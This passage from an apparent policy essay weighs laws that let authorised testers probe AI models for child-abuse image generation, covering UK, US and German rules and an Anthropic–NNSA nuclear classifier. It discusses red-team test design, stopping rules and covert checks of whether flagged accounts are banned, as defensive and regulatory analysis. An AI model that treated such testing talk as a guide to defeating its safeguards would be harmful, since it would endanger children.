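The defence allows companies to test their models but does not require them to. The NSPCC, a British children's charity, wants testing to be compulsory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords who campaigns for children's safety online, also objected in March 2026 that the defence was "permission, not obligation", according to Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026).

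In November 2025, Kidron had proposed requiring online services, including those that offer generative AI, to assess the risk that people could use them to create child abuse images. Services that found a risk would have had to agree on a remedy with Ofcom or, if they fell outside the Online Safety Act, with the National Crime Agency. A company outside the Act that failed to do so could have faced a penalty of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater, according to Parallel Parliament's *All 9 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Crime and Policing Act*. Her March 2026 version would have required companies to reduce any risk within 14 days.

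Hanson objected that the original proposal would place "unmanageable and unnecessary operational burdens" on the two bodies and duplicate the Online Safety Act. Lord Clement-Jones, who supported Kidron, replied that protecting children was those bodies' primary duty and that Parliament had designed the Online Safety Act before generative AI became widespread. In the same debate, another peer asked what standard the assessments would have to meet and what would happen if a company did one badly. Section 72 of the final Act, where Kidron's duty would have gone, omits it.

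The peer's question points to a real weakness, because a company could complete a compulsory risk assessment without any live test. It could describe its training data and filters and conclude that the risk is low. A duty to test would produce better evidence, but Parliament could not reasonably impose one while the test might be a crime, so the defence has to come first. Even then, a duty to assess whether a model can create abuse images would not require a company to check whether it bans the people who try to create them.

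### Three objections to the defence

Offenders could abuse the defence by claiming that the images on their computers came from a safety test. The British scheme deals with this fairly well because testers need authorisation in advance, which police can check. An offender could still get a job with an authorised organisation, so the organisation would need to vet its staff, log every request and prevent anyone from testing alone.

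Another objection is that companies that don't want to test still won't. A company might even prefer not to know that its model can produce CSAM, because it would have to act if it knew. But fear of prosecution discourages some people who do want to test, such as those at Thorn. The defence would also take away a company's excuse that testing is illegal. And an authorised charity could test any model that the public can download, even if the developer didn't want it to.

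The most serious objection is that successful tests create new abuse images. One of them might resemble a real child, who has not agreed to it and may never find out. Tests would produce few images compared with offenders. AISI cites an IWF report of 3,512 AI-generated abuse images on a single dark-web forum in one month. Test images would also be stored securely instead of circulating. But neither point justifies making more images than a test needs.

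The number of illegal images a test needs to create depends on what the tester wants to learn. Suppose a generator produces an illegal image in one of every 20 attempts. A tester who makes 1,000 attempts to measure that rate precisely will create about 50 illegal images. A tester who only wants to know whether the safeguards can fail can stop at the first one, after about 20 attempts on average. If 300 attempts on another generator produce no illegal images, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate for such requests is below about 1%. Regulations could therefore require testers to stop after the first illegal image unless they can explain why they need another.

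A test of bans may not need to generate any images. If the provider agrees, a filter could block every test request before the generator runs, while the flag still goes to reviewers as usual.

### Proposals in the United States

Only Congress can protect testers from federal prosecution. Pfefferkorn has proposed a narrow federal safe harbour for people who test AI models for CSAM. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* calls instead for states to protect good-faith testing. Such laws could make state prosecutions less likely but, like Arkansas's exemption, would leave the federal offences in place.

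Under a good-faith rule, unlike the British scheme, a tester would not need a minister's approval beforehand, so a university researcher or journalist might qualify. But a prosecutor or court would judge the tester's good faith afterwards, and an offender could also claim to have been testing in good faith. Requiring testers to register a plan with an independent body before they start would make false claims easier to spot, though it would exclude some outsiders.

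A useful federal safe harbour would have to cover producing, receiving and possessing an image, as well as unsuccessful requests. It would also need to specify what a provider should do when it discovers a test. If providers still had to report to NCMEC, a protected tester could set off a police investigation. A safe harbour limited to companies that test their own models would avoid much of this difficulty, but would not help an outsider who wants to know whether those companies ban offenders.

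The PROACTIV AI Data Act, which US senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced in 2025, would encourage developers to search their training data for known abuse images. It would not settle whether someone may ask a finished model to produce such images. No federal safe harbour for such tests appears to have become law by December 2026.

### How German police enter closed forums

In 2020 Germany changed its law to let some officials use artificial abuse images in covert operations. Online forums where offenders exchange CSAM often require newcomers to upload some, on the assumption that police officers cannot, and the change was meant to let investigators meet this requirement.

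Under section 184b of the German Criminal Code, officers may share an artificial image during a criminal investigation if it does not show a real event and was not made using a picture of a child or teenager. They may do so only if the investigation would otherwise be hopeless or much more difficult. Section 110d of the Code of Criminal Procedure requires a court's approval, and the application must explain how the officers have prepared for the operation. In an emergency, a prosecutor can approve the operation, but the police must stop if the court has not agreed within three working days.

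The German law shows that a legislature can authorise the covert use of artificial abuse images against people who have not consented, but it doesn't by itself justify testing AI companies the same way. Police investigate suspected criminals who would destroy evidence if warned, whereas a regulator can order a company to hand over its records. The exemption also covers only officials, so a German charity or researcher could not use it to test a chatbot.

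German law requires officers to show that other methods would fail or be much harder. Section 111 of the British Act does not require testers to show that a safer test could not answer their question, but UK ministers could make this a condition of every authorisation. For covert tests, where the provider cannot object beforehand, they could also copy the German requirement for court approval.

The German rule on how the image was made would be harder to copy. Police can choose an image and check where it came from before they upload it, but a tester who asks a commercial generator for an image cannot control what it produces and may get one that resembles a child in the training data.

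### Nuclear secrets and a shared classifier

The United States has tried another arrangement for nuclear weapons, in which the government keeps the dangerous information and helps a company test its safeguards. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about nuclear weapon design is secret unless the government declassifies it. US officials hold that this applies even to information that a private person works out independently. An AI company therefore can't collect real weapon designs to check whether its model would reveal them.

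Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile. NNSA experts with access to nuclear secrets assessed Claude for nuclear risks. They also gave Anthropic a list, suitable for staff without that access, of signs that distinguish worrying conversations from harmless ones about subjects like nuclear power and medicine. Anthropic used the list to develop a classifier. In August 2025 the company reported that the classifier had sorted artificial conversations with 96% accuracy in early tests and was already in use on Claude's traffic.

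A similar division of labour could work for CSAM. An authorised body such as the IWF could keep the illegal images, run a provider's classifier on them and tell the provider only how many the classifier missed, so the provider's engineers would never need to see the images. The engineers would learn less about why the classifier failed, which is already a problem for Thorn, but the body could describe the errors in general terms.

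The comparison has limits. A nuclear expert can check a model's answer against existing secrets, while a successful test of an image generator creates a new illegal image. Anthropic also cooperated fully with the agency, and the reported accuracy is for a classifier and doesn't cover what happens to the accounts it flags. To learn whether a flag leads to a ban, the agency could send some of the artificial conversations from ordinary accounts, with the agreement of a few managers at Anthropic. It would not have to reveal any secrets, because the conversations only have to show the warning signs.
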